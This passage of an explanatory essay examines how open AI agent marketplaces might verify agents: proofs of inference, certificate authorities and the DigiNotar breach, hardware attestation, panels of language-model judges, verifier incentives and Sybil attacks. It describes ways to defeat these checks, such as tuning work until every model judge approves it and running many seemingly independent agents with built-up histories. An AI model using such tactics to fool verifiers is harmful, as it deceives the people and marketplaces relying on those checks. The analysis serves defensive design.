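The most technically ambitious check is a proof of inference, which is cryptographic evidence that a particular model produced a particular output. The model's provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model computed it. The buyer can check the proof without having the model or repeating the work. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

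Producing these proofs is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with only 16 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The three versions tested took about 104, 222 and 526 seconds on 32 processor threads. For a seven-billion-parameter model and 1,024 tokens, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system that uses a graphics processor, took 33.6 seconds. That time excludes setup and verification, and is 341 times as long as running the model without a proof.

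These figures depend heavily on the setup. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size, more than ten times as long. The first figure also comes from a single run.

Proving time is falling quickly, though. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor, and Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. However, *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, reached a similar speed with zero-knowledge proofs on a different type of model.

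At Sable's rate, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes 15 to 24 seconds. Suppose the translation agent in Lyon uses such a model and processes 50,000 tokens to translate the tender document. The proof would take 13 to 20 minutes, compared with more than 13 hours at zkLLM's rate. If renting a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the proof would add a dollar or less to a $60 job. The actual cost would be higher because some of the work grows faster than the length of the text, but cost alone no longer rules out proofs for jobs like this.

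The architects would still learn less from such a proof than they might hope. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes what a proof for a commercial model service should show. Roughly, it should show that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed model, settings and hidden instructions, that this computation produced this answer to this request, and that any deviations stay below public limits. The committed configuration could include an instruction to leave out awkward clauses, so a valid proof could accompany a wrong translation.

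Lighter methods check only a sample of the computation. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of all the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds. The buyer's computer checks a small part of that record in 12.44 milliseconds, although it must download about 3.4 megabytes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) presents another light method, which detected about 96% of the manipulations in its tests but does not prove that the whole computation was correct. These methods would soon catch a provider that often swaps models, but might miss one that does so for a single valuable request.

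The figures below compare the checks when each is applied once to all 100,000 agents in the example. Those for human review and the price of a behavioural test are assumptions, and the rest come from the measurements above.

| Check | One check | 100,000 agents | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Under 1 millisecond | Under 2 minutes | Verifier |
| Credentials and a small live task | 13.5 seconds, mostly waiting | About 8.5 hours at the highest measured rate | Both sides |
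| Proof of operator or code | 15–40 seconds to produce, 14–93 milliseconds to check | Up to 2.6 hours of checking | Applicant |
| Human review | 2 minutes | 3,333 hours | Verifier |
| 300,000 tests of behaviour | $3,000 | $300 million | Verifier |
| Proof of one 1,000-token answer | 15–24 seconds to produce | About 430–670 hours of proving | Applicant |

The last row covers one answer from each agent. An agent that gives 1,000 answers a day would need 1,000 proofs a day, so the number of proofs grows with the amount of work as well as the number of agents.

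### Let's Encrypt, a check that does scale

Let's Encrypt, a verification system run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), already operates at a larger scale than any agent marketplace. It issues certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. A certificate links a public key to a domain name, so a browser can tell it has reached the right domain.

Let’s Encrypt's *How It Works* and Let’s Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describe the process, which normally involves no people:

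1. Software on the website's server creates an account key and asks for a certificate for a domain.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a token, which in this case is a string of characters made up for this request.
3. The software puts a file at an agreed place on the website. The file contains the token and a fingerprint of the account key.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file from several points on the internet. This makes it harder for an attacker to fool the check by hijacking one route.
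5. If the file is correct, the software sends the public key for the website, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and records it in public logs.

Each certificate renewal repeats the process. Let's Encrypt was serving 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier, and had issued more than seven billion certificates over its first decade, according to ISRG's annual report (2025). In late September 2025, Let's Encrypt issued more than ten million certificates in one day for the first time, according to ISRG's anniversary post (2025). The annual report lists 25 staff, who also work on ISRG's other projects.

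Let's Encrypt's cost per website fell as it grew. According to a 2020 news report reposted on SoylentNews, it had a budget of $2.61 million and served 46 million websites in 2017, compared with $3.35 million and 192 million websites in 2020. That works out to 5.7 cents per website in 2017 and 1.7 cents in 2020.

Repeat checks are about to become more frequent. Let's Encrypt's default certificate lifetime will drop from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). Let's Encrypt advises websites to renew after about two thirds of the lifetime, so a typical site will renew about twelve times a year instead of six. Let's Encrypt seems able to handle the increase. Its operator, ISRG (2024), was already considering issuing 100 million certificates a day, 20 times as many as it issued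 then.

So individual verification can scale to hundreds of millions of participants. It works here partly because the applicant's software does much of the work and a computer can decide whether the check passes, and partly because the claim is very narrow. Let's Encrypt (2015) explained that such a certificate covers only the link between a key and a domain, not who runs the site or what is on it.

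Let's Encrypt certifies only that an applicant controls a domain, which removes most of the problem with false applicants. A fraudster who registers a misleading domain and requests a certificate for it does control that domain, so the claim is true and Let's Encrypt doesn't need a reviewer to look for a lie.

The fraudster can then use the certificate to look respectable. Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites* summarises an analysis of 15,270 certificates with "PayPal" in the name, which Let's Encrypt issued in about a year. From a sample of 1,000 domains, the analyst estimated that 96.7% of the certificates were for phishing sites, which imitate a real company to steal passwords. The security company Netcraft also found phishing sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, even though Let's Encrypt was then checking applications against a list of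 known dangerous sites and blocking certain names.

An agent marketplace could copy this method to link each agent's key to a domain, probably for pennies a year. As with Web Bot Auth, it still might not know which company is behind the domain. Few websites pay for a deeper check. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a company blog post based partly on Cloudflare data, reports that 96.8% of certificates verify only the domain. Cost may not be the only reason, since a certificate that also names a verified company doesn't encrypt the connection any better.

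## Who verifies the verifiers

Even when a check is accurate and takes little effort, the architects in Lyon still depend on whoever carried it out. Their agent accepted the translation company's credential because an issuer had signed it. If that issuer signs whatever its customers send in, the credential is worth very little, so the architects have a reason to check the issuer too.

If an auditor certified the issuer and a national body accredited the auditor, the architects can ask the same question about the auditor and the national body. The chain can continue forever, in which case nobody has time to follow it; it can loop, as when two issuers vouch for each other; or it can stop at a trust anchor. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic who argued that every justification takes one of these three forms.

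Having issuers vouch for each other in a loop doesn't help much, because two dishonest issuers can do this as easily as two honest ones, and one party may be running both. In practice, the chain of verification stops at an anchor, an issuer that is trusted without another issuer vouching for it. Architects need to know how much depends on that anchor and what happens if it fails.

### Long chains and long lists

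Suppose a chain has five links, each of which does its job properly 99% of the time. If the links fail independently, the whole chain works with probability

0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.951

or about 95% of the time. The independence assumption makes little difference here. However the failures are related, the figure can't fall below 95% or rise above 99%. A one-in-twenty risk may be acceptable for a $60 translation, though probably not for a large bank transfer.

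Long lists of issuers are more dangerous. Suppose the architects accept a credential from any of 100 issuers, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one compromise during the year is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. Whoever controls the compromised issuer can sign a credential in the name of any company, including companies that have only ever dealt with the other 99. The translation company could choose the most careful issuer in the world and still have an impostor using its name.

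Independence between issuers matters much more in this case. If all 100 issuers run the same software, they may fail together. The chance of at least one compromise could then be as low as 1%, but a compromise would give an attacker control of every issuer.

An open system tends to gain issuers as it grows, because new countries and industries bring their own. At the same 1% rate, the chance of at least one compromise a year is 9.6% with ten issuers and 95% with 300.

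### The flaw that left no trace in the source code

The architects might try to avoid trusting an issuer by inspecting the seller's software themselves. Reading it would not be enough, for a reason that Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, demonstrated with a compiler. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a machine. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, worked in three steps:

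1. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program. When it compiled that program, it added a second password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code as well. Whenever someone used it to build a new compiler, it inserted both changes.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source code.

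From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, but every new compiler built with the old one inherited the flaw. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted code. He added that such flaws are harder to find at lower levels, and almost impossible to detect in processor microcode.

The translation agent also depends on layers beneath its source code, including a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Its language model is even harder to inspect, because nobody can read the model's parameters the way they would read a program.

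David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) gives a partial answer to Thompson. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two match exactly, the suspect compiler contains no hidden flaw unless the second compiler has a matching one. The tester still has to trust that the two unrelated compilers don't share a hidden flaw, but that is much easier to believe than that one particular compiler is clean.

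### DigiNotar

Web certificates provide a long record of how trust anchors fail. Browsers and operating systems accept certificates from a built-in list of issuers, called certificate authorities, such as Let's Encrypt. Any authority on the list can generally issue a certificate for any website, so the calculation for 100 issuers applies fairly well.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that notaries had founded in 1998. Browsers worldwide trusted it, and it also issued certificates for Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated a 2011 breach of its network. According to the final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find.

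DigiNotar missed one false certificate, which covered Google's websites. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users, which may have exposed the users' passwords and messages. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, although this is only a rough guide to the number of people. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the first known public sign was a forum post by an Iranian user whose Chrome browser had warned about the certificate. DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, 50 days after the first false certificate was issued.

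An outside firm regularly audited DigiNotar and tested its defences, Prins reports, but investigators found unpatched web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines they examined. The certificate servers stood in a physically well-protected room, but a single weak password gave access to all of them. The outside checks added another link to the chain of verification, but they evidently failed to get these weaknesses fixed.

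After the breach, nobody could establish exactly what the intruder had done. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers, which held most of the logs. Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, so investigators could use suspicious entries as clues but could not treat a clean log as proof that nothing had happened. They identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. The software may also have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those of honest customers.

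*Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for failing to report the attack immediately. It adds that browser makers and the Dutch government took steps to limit the damage once the breach was public. Fox-IT explains that the standards for web certificates required software makers to remove the affected authorities from their lists. According to SecurityWeek, DigiNotar went bankrupt and its parent company, VASCO, closed it down. The system removed the failed trust anchor, but only after the attackers had used it against some 300,000 addresses.

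### Making issuers work in public

The main technical response was Certificate Transparency, in which issuers send each new certificate to a public log and receive a signed timestamp. Many browsers now refuse certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

A log's operator needs to be able to prove that it hasn't quietly removed an entry. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until only one is left. Changing any old certificate would change this final fingerprint. Proving that one certificate is among a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

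*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the second version of Certificate Transparency and describes its limits. The logs let others discover a false certificate but don't prevent an issuer from signing one. A dishonest log can also show different versions of itself to different people, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism compares the versions. Even the defence against spam depends on trust anchors, since a log accepts only certificates that lead back to an issuer on its approved list.

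Somebody also has to read the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case where the company didn't do this properly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Fina apparently issued them as internal tests.

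The certificates were in the public logs the whole time. Cloudflare operates such logs and offers customers a service that watches them, but its own system didn't raise alerts for certificates that cover numerical addresses. It had also left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many to review by hand. Outsiders found the certificates in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first. Cloudflare's staff misrouted two private reports before picking up a public one, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), which noted that three of the certificates were still valid.

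Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to confirm this. The certificates were discovered partly by luck, because most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't require a certificate to be in a log, and a malicious issuer could have left these out.

Public logs would be useful for agent credentials too. If an impostor obtained a credential in the translation company's name, the company could find it in the log and complain. But most small companies would not watch a log every day. They would probably pay a monitoring service, which someone would then have to verify as well.

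This method also depends on a real victim noticing. Fina's test certificates named a fictional organisation, "TEST D.D.". If an agent issuer vouches for a translation company that doesn't exist, no owner is watching for misuse of the name.

### What hardware attestation leaves to trust

Attestation looks like a way around human issuers, because a machine produces the evidence. It actually involves several parties. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the roles, which would work like this if the architects wanted to know whether the seller runs the document-deleting version of its agent:

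- The *attester* is the seller's machine, which produces signed evidence about its software.
- The *endorser*, usually the hardware's manufacturer, vouches that the machine can collect and sign this evidence reliably.
- The *reference value provider*, often the maker of the software or device, supplies the fingerprints that the evidence should match.
- The *verifier* compares the evidence with those fingerprints and produces a result.
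- The *relying party* is the architects' agent, which decides what to do with the result.

The architects could in principle act as their own verifier. But a 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to assess such complex evidence, so most will depend on someone else to do it.

The machine gathers its evidence in layers. When it starts, code in read-only memory measures the next program before running it. That program does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the agent. Nothing measures the read-only code itself, so the verifier relies on trusting the manufacturer. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

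Birkholz and colleagues recognise that the verifier may itself be compromised. They suggest a relying party can ask the verifier to attest its software first, and accept its results only if that check passes. This can catch a verifier infected with malware, but the relying party still needs a trust anchor for the verifier's hardware. If each side wants to check the other before revealing anything sensitive, one of them also has to show its evidence first, to a party it doesn't yet trust.

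Physical possession of a device makes several kinds of attack possible, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may therefore trust machines on its own premises but not those that other people own. In an open system, the machine often belongs to the stranger whose agent needs checking. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to servers to extract keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can forge evidence that a verifier accepts as genuine.

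Renting the machine from a large cloud company reduces this danger, because the seller never touches the hardware, but the architects then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

Other ways of verifying an AI computation rest on different assumptions. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, compare three:

| Method | What the relying party has to trust |
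|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics behind the proof |
| Results that stand unless someone challenges them in time | At least one honest challenger |
| Attestation from protected hardware | The hardware's manufacturer |

According to Xia and colleagues, cryptographic proof requires no trusted parties. That is true for proving that a particular model produced an answer, assuming the proof software has no bugs, but the relying party still needs somebody to tell it that the model is a good translator. Xia and colleagues also find that industry is settling on hardware because it is fast and already available, although they rank its guarantees as the weakest of the three methods.

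### Language models as judges

Some claims need judgement rather than a signature check. A person can judge a translation, for example, but is slow and expensive, so the obvious substitute is another language model. In the authentication system by Xu and colleagues, the verifier uses a language model to judge whether an agent has completed a small task.

A single judge makes mistakes, so a marketplace might use several. Suppose each judge misses 10% of bad translations. If the judges err independently, three of them will all miss a bad translation only 0.1% of the time (0.1<sup>3</sup>), and each additional judge cuts that rate tenfold.

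But different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

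Suppose instead that 5% of bad translations fool every model, and the judges' remaining mistakes are independent. Each judge still misses 10% overall, but three judges together now miss about 5%, fifty times the earlier figure. Ten judges would also miss about 5%.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly, because the study used multiple-choice questions rather than translations and its models are more than a year old. Still, if models become more similar as they become more accurate, using better ones won't necessarily make a panel more diverse. A dishonest seller can also look for shared blind spots by running the popular models itself and adjusting its work until they all approve it. Adding one human reviewer to the panel may help more than adding another model, because people probably make different mistakes.

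### Why a paid checker may not check

A competent verifier may still skip the work. Suppose the marketplace pays a verifier $2 to review each translation, and a proper review costs the verifier $1.50. If 999 in 1,000 translations are fine, a verifier that approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time and saves $1,500 per 1,000 jobs. Its reports look almost the same as a diligent verifier's.

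Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the *verifier's dilemma* in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*. The paper is about cryptocurrency networks where computers earn money for adding transactions but nothing for checking other people's. A computer that skips a slow check gains a head start on its rivals.

The marketplace could instead pay only for the errors that a checker finds. If checking a job costs c, an error earns a reward R, and a share p of jobs contain errors, checking pays only when

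pR > c

If a check costs $1.50 and the reward is $300, checkers break even when p is 0.5%. If sellers cheat less often than that, checkers lose money and stop, which makes cheating attractive again. The error rate will therefore tend to stay near 0.5% rather than fall to zero. A reward of $3,000 would lower this to 0.05%, but it would also tempt a seller to plant errors for a friendly checker to find, unless the seller loses at least as much as the checker gains.

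Planting known errors is more promising when the marketplace does it. If 1% of jobs contain a planted error and the checker pays a penalty for missing one, a penalty above $150 makes honest checking cheaper than skipping. This only works if the checker can't recognise the planted jobs and can't escape the penalty by reappearing under a new name. Relying parties must also trust the marketplace to run the scheme properly.

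The problem can become worse with more checkers. The challenge-based method in the table above needs only one honest challenger, which sounds easy to find among thousands of users. Suppose, though, that each user of a result will lose $2 on average if nobody checks it, and that checking costs $1. Let s be the chance that any given user skips the check. A user who skips bears the loss only if the other n − 1 users skip too, so the two choices cost the same when

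2s<sup>n−1</sup> = 1

With two users, each checks half the time, and 25% of the time nobody checks. With ten, each checks only about 7% of the time because each expects someone else to do it, and 46% of the time nobody checks.

This model assumes that users are selfish and can't coordinate. Real systems sometimes do better, because one user has far more at stake than the others or because someone is interested enough to volunteer. The people who reported Fina's certificates were apparently such volunteers. But relying mainly on volunteers is risky in a large agent market, where most transactions are small and uninteresting.

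### Why stopping somewhere can be good enough

A strong reply to this regress is that every working trust system, open or closed, accepts some authority without verifying it further. A border officer accepts a passport without auditing the office that issued it. Browsers kept using certificates after the DigiNotar breach, and people kept banking and shopping online. If the regress made verification worthless in open systems, it would also make it worthless for passports and company networks, which is plainly wrong.

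A relying party needs trust anchors that rarely fail, whose failures do limited damage and come to light quickly, and which it can replace. The web shows that such anchors are possible. The reply succeeds against anyone who demands proof that assumes nothing, but a relying party doesn't need such proof.

One way to limit the damage is to restrict what each issuer can vouch for. The definition of a trust anchor used by Birkholz and colleagues already allows this, because it pairs a key with data on the kinds of information the key can vouch for. For example, an issuer might be trusted to vouch only for French companies. A relying party can also require credentials from two issuers, much as Wheeler used two compilers. The table compares these choices, again assuming that each issuer independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year.

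| Credentials that the relying party accepts | Yearly chance that an attacker could forge them for a given company |
|---|---|
| From any one of 100 issuers | 63% |
| From any two of 100 issuers | 26% |
| From any one of 10 issuers | 9.6% |
| From the one issuer responsible for that company | 1% |
| From any two of 10 issuers | 0.4% |

The last arrangement is far safer than the first, but honest companies have to pay for two credentials. Ten issuers also have considerable power to shut out newcomers, which fits poorly with an open system.

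Competition between issuers helps only if those who rely on an issuer, or someone acting for them, decide whether to trust it. The translation company picks and pays its own issuer, so it may prefer one that asks few questions. On the web, browser makers counteract this by choosing which issuers to trust on their users' behalf. Chrome and Mozilla decided not to trust new certificates issued after November 2024 by Entrust, a large authority, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com. Browser makers also choose separately. When the mistaken certificates came to light, Microsoft trusted Fina, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not, which protected their users.

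Agents don't yet have an equivalent of the browser makers. Reid and colleagues describe governance in open environments, where it exists at all, as polycentric, meaning that it has several centres and none is in overall charge. Large model developers, payment networks or marketplaces could each maintain a list of acceptable issuers, and a small operator could adopt one of these lists instead of investigating issuers itself.

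The number of anchors also doesn't have to grow in step with the number of agents. Ten issuers could serve ten million agents if each check requires little enough work, so the regress alone doesn't stop verification from scaling. But relying on so few issuers concentrates the risk. An issuer that vouches for a million agents is a much more valuable target than one that vouches for a thousand, so its 1% chance of compromise may rise unless its security improves as it grows.

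## How one operator can appear as many agents

Even if every agent in the marketplace had an accurate credential, the architects in Lyon could still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose they ask three well-reviewed agents for a second opinion on their translation, and all three approve it. If the translation company also runs those agents, the architects don't have an independent opinion.

The four claims behind the word "verified" each concern a single agent, so none of them shows whether agents are independent of one another. A relying party could check the key, principal, software and past behaviour of every reviewer and still miss that the reviewers share an owner, particularly if that owner has registered a separate company for each one.

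### When running many agents is harmless

One principal often has good reasons to run many agents. The translation company might run 200, one for each client, to keep clients' confidential documents separate. A buyer who deals with one of these agents has no reason to object to the others.

The harm comes from counting the 200 agents as independent, whether as votes, satisfied customers or rival bidders. A relying party can ask whether knowing that the agents share a principal would change its decision. It usually wouldn't for someone hiring a translator, but it would for someone collecting second opinions. Disclosing the common principal would therefore be enough, whereas a cap on agents per operator would burden honest companies.

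### How many identities a party's resources can support

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a computer on a network can verify, without a trusted authority, that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. In its model, each honest party presents one identity, while a dishonest party may present several. The network delivers every message, and all parties can use cryptography. Real networks are less favourable to the defender, which makes the paper's negative results stronger.

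Two strangers can directly show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. A tester can therefore set a task that uses up bandwidth, storage or computing power. To test computing power, the tester sends each identity a random number y. The identity must find numbers x and z such that the digital fingerprint of x, y and z joined together ends in a set number of zeros. Finding them takes trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the work, but the tester can check the answer with a single calculation.

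The test task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to complete. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore present at least ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down), which is Douceur's first result. A well-designed test can hold the attacker to that number but can't reduce it.

Suppose the marketplace wants to admit agents that run on an ordinary laptop, so it sets a puzzle that a laptop can solve in ten minutes. An operator who rents the equivalent of 5,000 laptops for those ten minutes can pass as 5,000 agents. At an assumed 10 cents per machine per hour, this costs about $83.

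### Why everyone has to take the test together

The operator needs to rent so many machines only if the tests happen at the same time. Otherwise, one laptop can solve the puzzles one after another. Running continuously, it would gain 144 identities a day, or more than 52,000 a year. Douceur's second result is that one dishonest party can present any number of identities unless the tester examines them all simultaneously.

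That is awkward for an open system, where agents can join at any time. A marketplace of 100,000 agents would have to retest all of them at the same time, interrupting their work for ten minutes, to admit one newcomer safely.

Storage tests are a partial solution. The tester gives each identity a large, incompressible file and keeps asking for random excerpts, so an operator has to store every file for as long as it keeps the identities. But the test works only if the file fills most of an honest participant's storage, which leaves little room for other work. Douceur suggests that the tester could send its own encrypted data, so the space isn't entirely wasted.

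### Why vouching does not solve the problem

An agent could skip most of these tests by accepting any stranger that at least q accepted agents vouch for. However, an attacker that controls q accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many new ones as it wants.

When a system accepts any new agent that q accepted agents vouch for, Douceur's third result gives two ways to add unlimited fake agents. Either q dishonest parties work together, or a smaller group of f parties has the combined resources of q + f of the weakest participants. For example, if five agents must vouch for a new one, a single party with six times the weakest participant's resources can pass the resource tests as five agents, then use them to vouch for any number of invented ones.

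The attack in his fourth result needs no false vouchers. Suppose an identity needs five vouchers to be accepted, 1,000 honest agents each test strangers at a time of their own choosing, and the attacker has only one laptop. It passes the tests of five honest agents under one name, then those of five others under a second name, and continues until it has 200 accepted identities. In general it gets ⌊c/q⌋ identities, where c is the number of honest agents and q is the number of vouchers required.

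This reduces how many dishonest operators a system can withstand. Methods for reaching agreement when some participants misbehave, known as Byzantine fault tolerance, commonly work only if fewer than a third of identities are faulty. A system with that limit could then withstand only about one faulty operator in 600.

A higher q makes both attacks harder, but an honest newcomer then needs more acquaintances to join. The number of dishonest parties also tends to rise as the system grows.

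### What Douceur concludes about central authorities

Douceur concludes that without a logically centralised authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. To rule them out by testing and vouching, a system would have to meet these conditions:

- All participants have nearly identical resources.
- All participants test all identities at the same time, in coordination.
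- If participants accept identities that they haven't tested themselves, the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system.

The four results are proven, but Douceur's statement that no large system can meet the conditions is a judgement about practice. That judgement is hard to dispute for AI agents, since some operators have a laptop and others have a data centre. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the weakness of such networks to the lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

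The authority doesn't have to issue certificates. Douceur says systems also rely on one when they identify computers by internet address, because a central body ultimately allocates the addresses, or when they use keys built into hardware. He warns that designers may depend on such an authority without realising it. One storage system he discusses relied on the central allocation of internet addresses, a safeguard that a proposed privacy feature in the next version of internet addressing would have largely undone.

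An authority isn't enough either, because it must also detect when the same party enrols twice. A business registry confirms that a company exists, but it will register ten companies for one owner. If ten issuers don't compare their records, one person can enrol with each of them. Dividing the work among issuers limits the damage when one is compromised but makes duplicates harder to find.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that researchers who propose resource tests often want to discourage false identities rather than prevent them, which is a more modest aim than Douceur's. Discouraging them may be enough against spam, where an attacker needs huge numbers of identities, but not when a few can decide the outcome, as with the three reviewers in Lyon.

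### Why AI agents make the problem worse

Douceur's results apply to any computers on a network, but language models have removed the practical difficulty of making many accounts look like different participants. Creating the accounts was always easy, but an operator had to run them with a script, which made them repetitive, or pay people to run them.

If each of 1,000 false identities takes a person five minutes a day, running them all takes about 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time jobs. If software agents run the identities instead, and each reads and writes 10,000 tokens a day, the total is 10 million tokens, which costs $10 a day at an assumed price of $1 per million.

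For that money, each copy can have its own instructions, memory and writing style, hold its own conversations, and build up a history. An operator could start 1,000 agents today, have them do small jobs honestly for a year, and then use them together. By then each agent would have different customers and reviews, and no single record would look wrong.

Looking for agents that resemble each other doesn't help much. A similarity filter would wrongly flag honest agents that write alike because their unrelated operators use the same popular model. It would also miss false identities that one operator runs on several models to make them differ.

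Tests that tell people from computers, such as CAPTCHAs, don't help here either. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, note that CAPTCHAs can stop a program from registering huge numbers of accounts. But in an agent marketplace, every legitimate participant is also a program, so a test that blocks programs would block them too.

### Second opinions and majority votes

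Douceur worried mainly about the effect on redundancy, the practice of giving the same task to several parties so that one bad party can't do much harm. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 honest reviewers and one operator adds 9,000 fake ones. If the marketplace picks three reviewers at random and goes with the majority, the operator controls at least two of the three about 97% of the time.

Redundancy can also protect secrets. The architects might split the tender document into four parts and send each to a different agent, so that nobody sees the whole text. With the same 9,000 false identities in the marketplace, there is a 66% chance that all four parts go to the same operator.

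Votes are even easier to capture, because the attacker doesn't depend on chance. If 1,000 honest agents vote to expel a seller for leaking documents, the seller needs 1,001 false identities to outvote them. At the earlier assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per application, those identities cost about 10 cents.

A different voting rule could remove the advantage of extra names, but it would largely ignore how many voters support each option. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an earlier proof by Conitzer for votes between two options. It shows that if anyone can create names without limit and nobody may ever gain by using more than one, essentially the best possible rule is to adopt an option when everybody votes for it and otherwise toss a coin. Under this rule, an option with 100 votes is no more likely to win than an option with one.

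The proof no longer applies if names cost something. Conitzer and Yokoo give a voting rule in which each side has a 50% chance of winning a tie, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leading side's chance, up to 100%. An extra name is then worth at most 1% of what the voter gains from winning, so a voter has no reason to pay more than that for one. But a seller with $1 million at stake would still pay up to $10,000 per name. The rule also hurts honest majorities, since a side that leads by 25 votes loses a quarter of the time.

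Checking only some of the voters is more promising. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) worked out when partial checks are enough to remove the gain from extra names. For a majority vote, the organiser counts the votes and, if the losing side has n, asks n + 1 of the leading side's voters to identify themselves. The organiser removes those who don't respond and repeats the procedure with the remaining votes.

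In the vote on the seller, the organiser checks all 1,001 of the seller's identities. The seller can answer for only one, because it has only one real identity. The organiser removes the other 1,000, leaving 1,000 votes for expulsion and one against. It then asks two of the honest voters to identify themselves and expels the seller. If all voters had been honest and had split 1,900 to 100, the organiser would have checked only 101 of them.

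This method still needs some way to tell real parties apart, so Douceur's conclusion applies to it, but it allows a sound vote without verifying everyone. Its main drawback is that honest voters who prefer to stay anonymous may lose their votes.

### Shedding a bad reputation

Reputation systems are supposed to help when nobody can verify a stranger in advance, because an agent that cheats gets bad reviews and loses business. But if new names are free, the agent can drop its old one and start again. Researchers call this whitewashing, and it requires only one name at a time. In their chapter on reputation systems, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat it separately from Sybil attacks, in which a user invents other users who leave it good feedback.

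In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much everyone else loses because of whitewashing. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both deal fairly, each gains 1. A player who cheats a fair partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

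When names are permanent, players can discourage cheating by dealing fairly with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when players can freely take new names, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as a newcomer whom everyone treats well.

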